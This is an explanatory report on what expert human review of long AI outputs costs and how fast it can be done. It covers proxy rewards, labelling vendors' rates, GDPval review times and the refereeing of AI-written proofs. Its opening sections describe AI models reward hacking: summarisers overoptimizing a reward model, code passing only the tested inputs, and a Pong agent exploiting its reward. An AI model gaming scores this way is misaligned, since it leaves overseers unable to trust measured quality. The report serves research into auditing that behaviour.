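# What expert human evaluation of long AI outputs costs, and how fast it can be done

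## What an expert label is and what makes up its cost

Expert human evaluation of AI outputs means paying people who know a field to judge an AI system's work in it. Developers use it to test finished systems. They also need it during training, because the scores that drive training mostly come from software, which can misjudge quality. Judging a short answer takes a few minutes. Judging a long report, a code change across many files, or an agent run (one attempt by an AI system at a task, using tools over many steps) can take hours, and experts charge for that time.

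### Training against a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task, an automatic scorer scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a million attempts to teach a model to summarise Reddit posts. People can't score that many attempts during training, so the scores have to come from something cheap.

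That number is the proxy reward. For code, it may be the share of tests that pass, and for prose, a grade from another model. In the Reddit work it came from a reward model, which developers train on human choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one a person would prefer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that developers then don't have to ask people about every output.

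Training increases whatever the scorer rewards, whether or not it is good work. At first the two mostly coincide, but later the model may find outputs that score well but that a careful reader would not like. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a range of summarisers to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training gave better summaries. With harder training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

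Researchers call the deliberate-looking version of this reward hacking, which *RH-Detect* (2026) defines as high measured reward without completion of the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) considers coding solutions that would pass an incomplete set of tests but fail the task itself. An example would be a program that returns the right answer only for the tested inputs.

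A developer who watches only the score cannot see any of this. Honest and exploitative answers can both score high, so *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that reward alone is not enough to tell them apart. The developer needs a second measurement from a source that training has not optimized against. This is usually a gold label, a careful expert judgement that developers treat as the best available measure of an output's real quality. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the quality indicated by the proxy reward and the quality indicated by gold labels for the same outputs. Gold-labelling a sample of outputs to measure this gap is called an audit.

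A sample is enough because the question is about the scorer's average behaviour, but it has to come from the right points in the training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting evidence before the shortcut appears, while it spreads, and afterwards, when the scorer is still rewarding it. An auditor who reads only outputs from the first and last versions of the model can detect hacking and still misjudge when it began. An audit meant to catch a problem early therefore needs fresh labels several times in a run, which multiplies the cost of labelling.

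### What labels cost when outputs were short

Early work on human preferences also needed fresh labels, but they cost little. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. People took three to five seconds to answer on average. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same training run cost roughly $25. When the team collected all the labels at the start instead of throughout training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

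Labelling text was slower, and the judges were less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 60,000 human judgements for each summarisation model and retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels came in. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The labellers liked this, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick check of accuracy. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time. They also warned against using the same pool of people to train a model and then evaluate it, because training rewards the model for exploiting that pool's habits. For an audit, this means that hurried labels from people whose shortcuts the proxy has already learned are not gold labels.

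Stiennon and colleagues responded by taking more care and spending more hours on labelling. They sent comparisons out in large batches, trained the labellers on shared examples and answered their questions in a chat room. Their dataset of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison, for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Collecting new batches then became routine. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the teams behind two well-known chat models of 2022 and 2023 typically gathered new comparisons and retrained every week. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls this procedure effective but expensive and slow.

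Even these labels were too expensive for mapping the proxy–gold gap in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as a developer optimises harder against a proxy, across many sizes of reward model. Measuring small effects at many data points would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a model instead. A reward model with 6 billion parameters acted as the "gold" judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used these labels to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

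The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let d stand for how far this selection moves the outputs from where they started (formally, the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions). The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The proxy score goes on climbing, so nothing in it marks the peak. Reinforcement learning gave a different formula with the same rise and fall. Since the gold judge was itself a model, the study is better evidence for the shape of the failure than for its size in any real system. It also shows how costly gold labels already were, at a time when the outputs were still short.

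### Forms of expert judgement

"Expert label" covers several kinds of work. Roughly from cheapest to dearest, a buyer can ask an expert to:

1. Check the final result. The expert looks at the answer or file and decides whether it is right, ignoring how the system got there.
2. Score the output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Someone has to write the rubric first, and it can miss whatever its writer did not think of.
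3. Compare two outputs. This means reading both, but people are more consistent at it than at giving absolute scores, as Christiano and colleagues found.
4. Read the whole transcript, the full record of an agent run: reasoning text, actions and tool results. An expert who wants to know whether a system solved the problem or tampered with the tests may have to do this.
5. Redo the task and set the output beside the expert's own work.

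A comparison always produces a winner, even when both outputs are unusable, so an audit that uses only comparisons can miss a decline in everything the model writes. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as a fixed reference and also collected ratings on a seven-point scale.

Much of a label's cost is the time spent reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a short passage of about 600 tokens, then 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it or 4 minutes to write one from scratch. Including reading, a comparison took 4 minutes and writing a summary took 6.5. When labellers made three comparisons per passage, the time per comparison fell to 1.8 minutes, but the labels were less independent of one another.

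Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took a little over one more. A conscientious judge of someone else's summary has to do the same reading, so judging saves very little time over writing a new one. Expert review costs much less than redoing the work when the work is slow to produce and quick to inspect, which may not be true of a good deal of long AI output.

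### The cost of one usable label

Whatever the form, the same few quantities set the price:

cost per usable label = (k × t × b + a) / y

Here k is the number of experts who grade each item, and t is the review time, in hours, that one expert needs to judge one output. The billed rate, b, is what the buyer pays per expert hour, including the vendor's share. The fixed cost per item, a, covers setup and settling disagreements, and y is the share of labels that pass quality control.

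Raising k adds little reliability for the labelling time it takes. In the Reddit work, taking the most common verdict of three labellers instead of a single verdict tripled the labelling hours and raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Discussion raised agreement more. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% where they had talked the cases over. Time spent talking counts towards a, and for hard items it may be a better use of hours than adding labellers.

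Quality control adds to the cost even when every label passes. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of their questions to measure agreement, so every 100 questions required 120 answers. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool for calibration. Dividing by y accounts for the labels that fail, which a buyer who pays by the hour still pays for. If half of the labels fail, each usable one costs twice as much.

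How strict to be about labeling errors depends on what the labels are for. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimated its annotators' error rate at 5–10% and found that these errors did little harm in most games, though a lot in one. Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence labels made their reward model worse. Training on tens of thousands of labels averages out many errors, but an audit may rest on a hundred expert verdicts, so each mistake moves the estimate.

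Both examples below set k = 1, a = 0 and y = 1. A five-minute comparison at $20 an hour costs $1.67. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts grading professional work took an average of 109 minutes per review. At a specialist's billed rate of $154 an hour, one label from a review of that length costs about $280, or 168 times as much. The higher rate accounts for a factor of nearly 8 and the longer review for a factor of nearly 22, so a buyer looking for savings should first try to reduce the review time.

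With more realistic settings of three graders, an assumed $50 of fixed cost and an assumed 80% of labels passing, the cost of the label rises from $280 to about $1,110.

### Throughput and turnaround

Throughput is the number of usable gold labels that a pool of experts delivers per week:

throughput = experts × weekly hours × y / (k × t)

If 20 experts each work 20 hours a week, 80% of labels pass, and each item has one grader, the group can deliver 3,840 five-minute comparisons or 176 of the 109-minute reviews a week. With three graders per item, it can deliver about 59 of those reviews. A buyer who can find more experts can raise these numbers in proportion.

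Adding experts helps much less with turnaround, the time from when an output exists to when its gold label arrives. If 60 outputs are ready at once and each needs one review of 109 minutes, twenty experts reviewing three each finish in about five and a half hours. Sixty experts finish in 109 minutes, and so would six hundred, because somebody still has to read each output from start to finish. Hiring therefore shortens the queue but cannot bring turnaround below t. Having extra graders review the same output in parallel doesn't add to turnaround, but any discussion of their disagreements afterwards does.

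Splitting a long output into pieces and giving each piece to a different person reduces the time each label takes. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with their books, and it let labellers work in minutes. But each labeller judged a summary only against the text it directly summarized, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries written by a model. This produces a different and weaker label than judging the whole output, because an expert who has read only one chapter of a ten-chapter report cannot tell whether the report's conclusion follows from the other nine.

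This floor hardly mattered in the early work, because t was seconds or minutes and nearly all the delay was queueing. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that the labellers never ran out. A developer whose outputs take hours to review can also pause, leaving expensive hardware idle, or keep training and receive reviews of a version of the model it has already replaced. An expert who does six hours of concentrated reading a day also needs two working days for a 12-hour review, even if it starts at once.

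## Hiring experts and what data vendors charge

A developer can start a review promptly only if an expert is already available. Large AI labs buy much of this expert time from data vendors, which hire professionals as contractors and bill developers for their hours. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake are among the best-known vendors.

Demand for experts is fairly recent. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, reported that developers were turning to doctors, lawyers and PhDs. The head of one start-up said the data he needed had gone from middle-school to expert level in a couple of years. Another, building a tool for dementia carers, said his labelling costs had risen 40% in a year.

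### Recruitment, screening and training

According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, applicants to Mercor submit a résumé and talk for 20 minutes to an AI interviewer, with up to three retakes. Some roles add a written exercise on sample model answers. A pass carries over to similar roles, so a physician who has shown diagnostic reasoning once doesn't have to show it again for every project. Before logging hours, contractors go through identity and background checks, sign a confidentiality agreement and fill in tax and payment forms.

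Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. This low rate is weak evidence of quality, because applying is quick enough to attract many unsuitable people. A short conversation can show that someone knows contract law, but not that they will notice a wrong citation on page 40 of a memo after three hours of reading. A buyer who wants gold labels should probably also pay candidates to do a trial on outputs with known faults.

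The wait for an expert varies widely. Mercor's *Biotechnology Expert*, a standing listing for a pool of scientists, tells applicants that a matching project may come within a week or take several months. In its *Medical Expert* listing for physicians, Mercor promises a reply within a few days of the interview, then a six-week project at 20 or more hours a week. People already in the pool can start much faster. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long Chinese report on this work, describes a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who waited weeks after her interview for a first offer. Her second offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call took place 45 minutes after she signed. A developer who expects to need rare specialists during a training run should therefore recruit them before it begins.

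Training tends to be brief. A communications expert told Bianet that hers was steep and isolating, with little human guidance. Other contractors usually do the quality control. On Katya's first project, people spent several hours on each task and then passed it to reviewers.

### Pay by field and the billed rate

Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investor-research profile, gives the same share. The billed rate is the expert's pay divided by that share:

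billed rate = pay / payout share

If workers receive 65% of what the buyer pays, the midpoint of the range, $100 of pay costs the buyer $154. The cost is $143 at 70% and $167 at 60%. Contrary Research cites an older figure of about 35%, which it calls a markup in one place and a take rate in another. A 35% markup on $100 of pay would make the bill $135, while a 35% take rate, which is a share of the bill, would make it $154. The Bloomberg report is consistent with a take rate.

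The most useful evidence of what experts are paid is the rates vendors advertise. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from September 2026, collects Mercor's pay ranges for the main professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' ads in October. Mercor listed consultants' pay on its site in January. The billed rates below assume that experts receive 65% of what the vendor charges.

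| Field | Advertised pay per hour | Estimated billed rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $110–250 | $169–385 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | $92–231 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | up to $615 | PYMNTS |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | $92–277 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | $262 | PYMNTS |
| Biotechnology scientists | $110–125 | $169–192 | Mercor |
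| Software engineers | up to $120 | up to $185 | PYMNTS |
| Management consultants | $100 | $154 | Mercor |
| Average AI trainer, all levels | $31 | $48 | Dagens PS |

Mercor compiled the last row itself from job sites. Other vendors' rates for doctors are similar. *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, by Cook, gives that rate for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. The article treats these as the same work, but only the first requires a medical degree. In Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, 21 unverified responses from physicians have a median of $185 and range from $100 to $420. One is from an anaesthesiologist at Handshake who reported $110.

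Mercor's claims about its average pay conflict. Contrary Research gives $85 for October 2025, and Fortune (2026) found $86 on the company's website in January. By November 2026 Mercor was advertising an average "contracted rate" of $90. But Dagens PS found $111 on another Mercor page in September, and chief executive Brendan Foody had put the average at around $125. The company may be averaging over different groups of people. For a budget, the advertised range for the field is a safer guide than any of these averages.

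Billed hours can also include time spent checking reviews. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to judge an output, and a second expert paid the same rate spends 15 minutes checking the verdict. At the vendor's rate of $154 an hour, those 75 minutes bring the cost of the label to $192.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* lists OpenAI among Mercor's top customers. The Information had earlier reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions that took about two hours each. For one question, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for measuring how DNA variants affect gene expression, then recommend one for thousands of variants on a budget under $50,000. Each answer cost about $200 in pay, or about $308 if a vendor billed for it and kept its usual share. Someone checking a model's answer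 to the same question would need much the same knowledge.

### Vendor or in-house staff

The Information reported in July 2026, based on financial documents it had seen, that Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue, before paying its contractors, in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, roughly $560 million, came from a few makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell.

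Laboratories pay vendors' margin largely for speed. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, younger AI companies and start-ups for Epoch AI, a research institute, half by call and half in writing. One founder said the established vendors' main attraction was that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a laboratory can hire. But another founder had recently seen substantially more work move in-house. Laboratories that do the work themselves avoid the margin, keep their training priorities private, and can use their own staff's expertise in fields such as AI research.

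How much a laboratory saves by hiring experts directly depends on how steady the work is. A laboratory that keeps 20 experts busy for 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, buys 20,000 hours. At expert pay of $100 an hour, the vendor's share is about $1.08 million, which would cover a small team to recruit and manage the experts directly. On a single audit of 300 hours, the vendor's share is about $16,000, which is too little to build a recruiting operation. In-house experts also expect to be paid in weeks when there is nothing to review.

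Relying on a vendor also carries risks. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale because Meta competes with them. After a security breach at Mercor in late March 2026, Meta suspended its work there indefinitely. A laboratory that stops working with its vendor would have to find and calibrate new experts, possibly in the middle of a training run.

### Why vendors sell tasks with automatic graders

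Vendors now also sell whole training tasks. A task consists of an instruction to an AI agent and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the agent's attempts. The vendor often also supplies the simulated software the agent works in, called an environment. For a legal memo or a financial model, experts write a rubric and an AI model applies it. The rubrics in the first version of APEX, Mercor's benchmark of professional work, averaged 29 criteria per task.

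A grader can score every attempt a model makes, whereas an expert label covers only one output. Software engineering had graders early because a computer can check whether code runs. Most other professional work had nothing similar, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict grading criteria, 凤凰网 reports. Foody, himself a vendor, says in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. Vendors also have a reason to prefer tasks to labels, because they can sell the same task to several customers, while a label on one laboratory's unreleased model is useless to everyone else.

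Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A complex software task might cost $20,000, though this is rare. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Environments cost extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and in one interviewee's experience, a good replica of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. These figures are recollections from a small group, some of whom sell the product, but buyers and sellers agreed on the $200 to $2,000 range.

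At a billed rate of $154 an hour, the price of one task in that range would buy between 1.3 and 13 hours of a specialist's time. A task at the low end therefore costs less than one 109-minute review, and it can supply scores for a whole training run. This gives laboratories a reason to spend additional money on tasks rather than reviews.

This leaves fewer experts free to check outputs, because they are writing criteria instead. One employee of an environment start-up estimated that customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmark environments. Writing a grader also makes someone a worse auditor of it, since an expert who forgot a criterion when writing the rubric may well overlook the same thing when reading the outputs. An audit of tasks bought from a vendor should therefore use people who had no part in building them, which is difficult when the vendor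 has only a handful of specialists in the field.

Vendors do some checking as they build tasks. Interviewees said the most important quality of a good task is resistance to reward hacking, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of testing. But this testing happens before the sale, and the buyer's model may later find shortcuts that the vendor's testers missed.

### How expert labelling goes wrong

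One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a younger AI company asked how a buyer could be sure that contractors weren't just using language models.

A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly for this reason. This is among the worst failures for an audit, because the buyer pays for a gold label and gets an automated grade. If the automated grader has the same weaknesses as the proxy reward, the proxy–gold gap will look smaller than it is. Warning signs include verdicts that arrive too quickly for the length of the document and comments that would fit any output. A more reliable check is to slip in outputs with faults that models are known to miss.

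The person doing the work may not be the person the vendor vetted. Sacra cites Forbes reports of suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network and of manipulated bonus payments. Mercor says it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing, but a buyer still can't tell from this whether the labels from those accounts were good.

Pay cuts and sudden cancellations drive people away. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes Musen, a Mercor project for Meta with some 5,000 labellers at its peak. Mercor told them on 11 November 2025 that it was ending the project, then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). This was generalist work, but better-paid projects end abruptly too. Katya's first one stopped two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later.

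Turnover matters more to an audit than to most other data work. If new reviewers take over halfway through a training run and grade more strictly, the developer may think the model has got worse. Having the new reviewers regrade some of the old outputs would distinguish stricter grading from a worse model, but the developer would pay to label those outputs twice.

The communications expert who spoke to Bianet said that soon after she joined, the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over. An expert who needs three hours but is paid for two will either stop reading early or work the third hour unpaid. Recorded review times then bunch just below the limit, and a buyer who uses them to plan the next audit will budget too little. Cook reports that Outlier's terms go further, letting it withhold some or all of a worker's accrued pay if it decides there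 has been a violation.

Confidentiality limits what outside experts can see. Managers told Katya only that her work was for "the client". Mercor says in its biotechnology listing that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. An audit of an unreleased model may require such information, for example when a transcript contains a laboratory's private code. The laboratory can remove the sensitive parts at the risk of hiding the fault, arrange special access, or use its own staff. Experts also have confidentiality obligations, so a banker can't use a former employer's deal files to check a model's valuation.

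The rates vendors bill also depend on whether they can legally treat workers as independent contractors, which is unsettled. In a class action filed in California in October 2025, the plaintiffs argue that Mercor and OpenAI should have treated workers as employees. If courts agree, vendors would owe overtime and other employment costs, and their rates would probably rise.

### How many expert hours the market supplies

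Vendors publish dollar figures and headcounts but not hours, so the hours have to be estimated. Mercor claims to pay out more than $4 million a day, or $28 million a week. That is about 310,000 hours a week at an average of $90 an hour, or 225,000 at Foody's $125. In NDTV's later *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody claims $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, as of November 2026. If 65% went to contractors, they received about $37 million a week, or 300,000 to 415,000 hours' pay at the same two rates.

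Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. As a rough check, that would mean each works between 7 and 14 hours a week, which is believable for people who mostly have other jobs.

The rest of the market is harder to estimate. Contrary Research gives annual revenues of $1.2 billion for Surge, $870 million for Scale, about $300 million for Turing, $134 million for Invisible Technologies and $100 million for micro1, or $2.6 billion together. Several of these figures date from 2024, and there is no figure for Handshake's data business. These companies also sell a lot of cheaper labelling. If they too pay out 65% of revenue, half of that goes to experts, and those experts average $90 an hour, they would supply around 180,000 expert hours a week.

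Adding roughly 300,000 hours from Mercor brings the total to about half a million expert hours a week, excluding laboratories' own staff. Other reasonable assumptions give totals between 300,000 and 800,000. The estimate is probably too high for highly qualified experts, because Mercor's payouts also cover generalists.

Sources disagree about whether there are enough experts. Foody told Fast Company that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, but he has an interest in saying so. Barber and Denain's founder thought experts were easy to find. Both could be right, because Mercor claims more than 5 million experts in its network and only a tiny fraction work in a given week. Vendors may be short of experts who can do the work to the required standard, and of staff to manage them.

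Only a small part of these hours goes to audit-like work. If the share were 1%, the whole industry would have 5,000 hours a week for audits, enough for about 2,750 reviews of 109 minutes each. With three graders per item and 80% of labels passing quality control, those reviews would produce about 730 usable labels. Narrow fields have far fewer hours available. If condensed-matter physicists supplied one expert hour in a thousand, all the laboratories together could buy 500 of their hours a week, enough for about 275 such reviews if the physicists did nothing else.

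## Grading long documents and professional work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has the best measurements of how long experts take to judge long professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and asked them to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and had experts grade several models' attempts.

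### How GDPval measured review time

A grader from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a detailed justification. The blinding was imperfect because the team removed model names from filenames but left the text unchanged. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

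Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each output, so evaluating one model required 1,980 comparisons. Reviews took 109 minutes on average, as measured by monitoring software. The experts estimated that doing a task took 404 minutes on average. The review ratio (review time divided by the time an expert would need to do the task) was therefore 0.27. At median US wages for each occupation, a review cost $86 and doing the task cost $361.

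This ratio also determines when a model's help is worth having. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result is worse than a human's. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time an expert needs for the task, and w the share of attempts that beat the human version. M is only a few minutes, so the expert saves time only if w is above roughly R/H, or 27%. By this calculation GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have slowed experts down. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

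Grading one model takes 1,980 × 109 minutes, or about 3,600 hours. That costs about $170,000 at median wages, or about $550,000 at a billed rate of $154 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven models, and grading all seven at the billed rate would cost about $3.9 million.

Twenty experts working 20 hours a week would need nine weeks to grade one model. But each of the 44 occupations needs its own graders. With three per occupation, 132 experts would each have about 27 hours of work, and they could finish in under two weeks if they were all available at once.

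A developer who only needs to know whether quality has dropped since the last audit can spend far less. With one output per task and one grader per output, the check requires 220 reviews, which take 400 hours and cost about $62,000 at the billed rate. That would be enough to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points.

### Biases in the GDPval figures

The 109 minutes covers only the first time each grader saw a question. That time includes reading the request and the reference files, so later comparisons on the same task probably went faster. If the same three people judged all three of a model's outputs, and the second and third each took half as long as the first, grading one model would take about 2,400 hours and cost $370,000. Ranking several outputs in one sitting could save more. Epoch AI describes each comparison as a choice between two deliverables, while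 Patwardhan and colleagues allow for more than two. For an audit that uses new tasks each time, 109 minutes is the right figure because every review is a first look.

The task times are less reliable than the review times because the experts reported them from memory. Other people in the occupation checked and corrected the estimates, which could still be too high or too low. The paper also gives two different average task times. Its cost analysis uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours), while its summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.5 hours, a median of 5 and a maximum of 100. Using 9.5 hours would lower the ratio of review time to task time from 0.27 to 0.19. Neither ratio is a safe guide to the longest tasks, because an average doesn't show whether review time grows in proportion to task time. A ratio of 0.27 would mean 27 hours of review for a 100-hour task.

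Median wages greatly understate the cost. At $86 for 109 minutes, the rate is $47 an hour, less than a third of $154 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts this experienced would cost more than the median.

The graders also disagreed with one another fairly often. Counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, two graders of the same output agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had chosen wins and losses at random. Other experts then reviewed outputs on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. They rated GPT-5's version better about 23% of the time, bad or catastrophic 29% of the time, and acceptable but weaker in most of the remaining cases. A recorded loss therefore didn't show how serious the faults were, and OpenAI had to pay for another round of review to find out. It would be cheaper to ask the first grader to rate how serious the faults are.

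### What takes the time

Checking sources often takes longer than reading the document. An expert who reads 250 words a minute would finish a 10,000-word research report in 40 minutes. If the report has 60 claims that cite a source, and finding and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes per claim, checking every claim would take another five hours. If the expert checked one claim in four, the whole review would take just under two hours, close to the GDPval average.

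But checking a quarter of the claims can easily miss false ones. If three of the 60 are false and the expert picks 15 at random, there is a 41% chance that the sample includes none of them. A good expert instead picks the claims that look odd or that the conclusion depends on, but this helps less when a model's false claims sound as ordinary as its true ones.

Calculations take time to check for a similar reason. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok often left out promised files or ignored the data provided. A grader notices a missing file almost at once. But all the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated, and to catch those errors a grader has to open the reference file and redo the calculation. Reviews will probably get slower as models stop making obvious mistakes, because the remaining ones will take more work to find. Graders already agreed with one another less about the stronger models,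 whose work was harder to tell from a human's.

### Books, research reports, law and medicine

Book summaries are an extreme case of a short output based on a long source. Wu and colleagues' labellers spent 12 hours or more reading each book, and later researchers looked for ways to avoid paying for that time. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge only whether summaries were coherent, which didn't require reading the book. They then built an automatic measure to replace these judgements, and estimated that it saved them 500 hours and $15,000, or $30 an hour.

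A coherent summary can still be false. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired people who had already read the books to check 3,158 claims in model-written summaries of 26 books. This cost $5,200, or $200 a book and $1.65 a claim. Also paying for 12 hours of reading per book at $30 an hour would have nearly tripled the bill.

An audit can sometimes use the same method. If the developer reuses a set of tasks throughout a training run and keeps the same graders, the graders can read the source documents once and judge many outputs against them. But they may start to skim, and a model trained on the tasks will look better on them than it is. The method doesn't work when each output draws on sources the graders haven't read, as a research report usually does.

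For research reports, some developers use the expert hours to write a list of grading criteria instead. Scale AI's *ResearchRubrics* (2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce about 2,500 criteria, an average of over an hour each. A grader with such a list knows what to look for but still has to check whether the report's claims are true.

Legal and medical work costs more per review mainly because the experts charge more. GDPval's graders included lawyers and nurses, and its 109 minutes per review is an average over all occupations. If lawyers and physicians each took that long, a lawyer's review would cost $170 to $420 at the billed rates estimated earlier, and a physician's would cost $310 to $700. A long contract or patient history would take longer than the average, and a short medical answer would take much less time.

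### Refereeing AI proofs

Mathematical proofs are among the hardest documents to grade because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it, so a referee can't check only some of the steps. Since February 2026 a group of mathematicians has been testing how well AI systems write proofs, using problems that the contributors have solved but not published. The first batch, described in *First Proof* (2026), had ten questions and no formal grading scheme. Anyone could submit answers, and mathematicians discussed them on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the answers were nearly impossible to vet.

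The organisers hired referees for the second batch, in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty specialists, three per problem, met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three people reviewed each proof.

The schedule allows a rough estimate of the time this took. Thirty people working two eight-hour days put in 480 hours, or about 12 hours per proof and four to six hours for each of the 78 to 117 reviews. The real figure could be lower, since the meeting time probably included conversation and lunch, or higher if some people kept reading afterwards.

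The way the AI proofs were written probably slowed the referees down. Human authors tend to explain most where an argument is hardest, so a referee knows where to concentrate. The AI proofs often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the difficult ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher.

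Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organisers told referees who were unsure how serious an error was to ask whether another mathematician's correction would need reviewing. If it would, the revision was major. Audits of other long outputs could use the same test, because it separates errors that require a second review from those that don't.

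Checking a proof takes much less time than finding one. One contributor, Larry Guth, spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his problem, or about 27 hours. A four- to six-hour review would give a ratio of review time to work time of about 0.15 to 0.23. Two others, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, spent four to five months on theirs, for a ratio of 0.01 or less. However, a buyer pays for the hours of review, whatever the ratio, and these reviews took two to three times as long as GDPval's.

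At $154 an hour, refereeing the second batch would have cost about $1,900 per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten proofs for a total of $117 in computing, so checking them at that rate would cost about 160 times as much as generating them. The organisers instead gave each referee modest research funding.

By October, checking proofs cost much more relative to producing them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the ten problems of the third batch for $36 and got seven right. Thirty referees again spent two days grading, this time no more than 45 proofs. On the same assumptions, checking Astra's ten proofs would cost about 450 times as much as producing them. Between the two batches, the cost of generating ten proofs fell by more than two-thirds, while the estimated cost of checking them fell by about an eighth.

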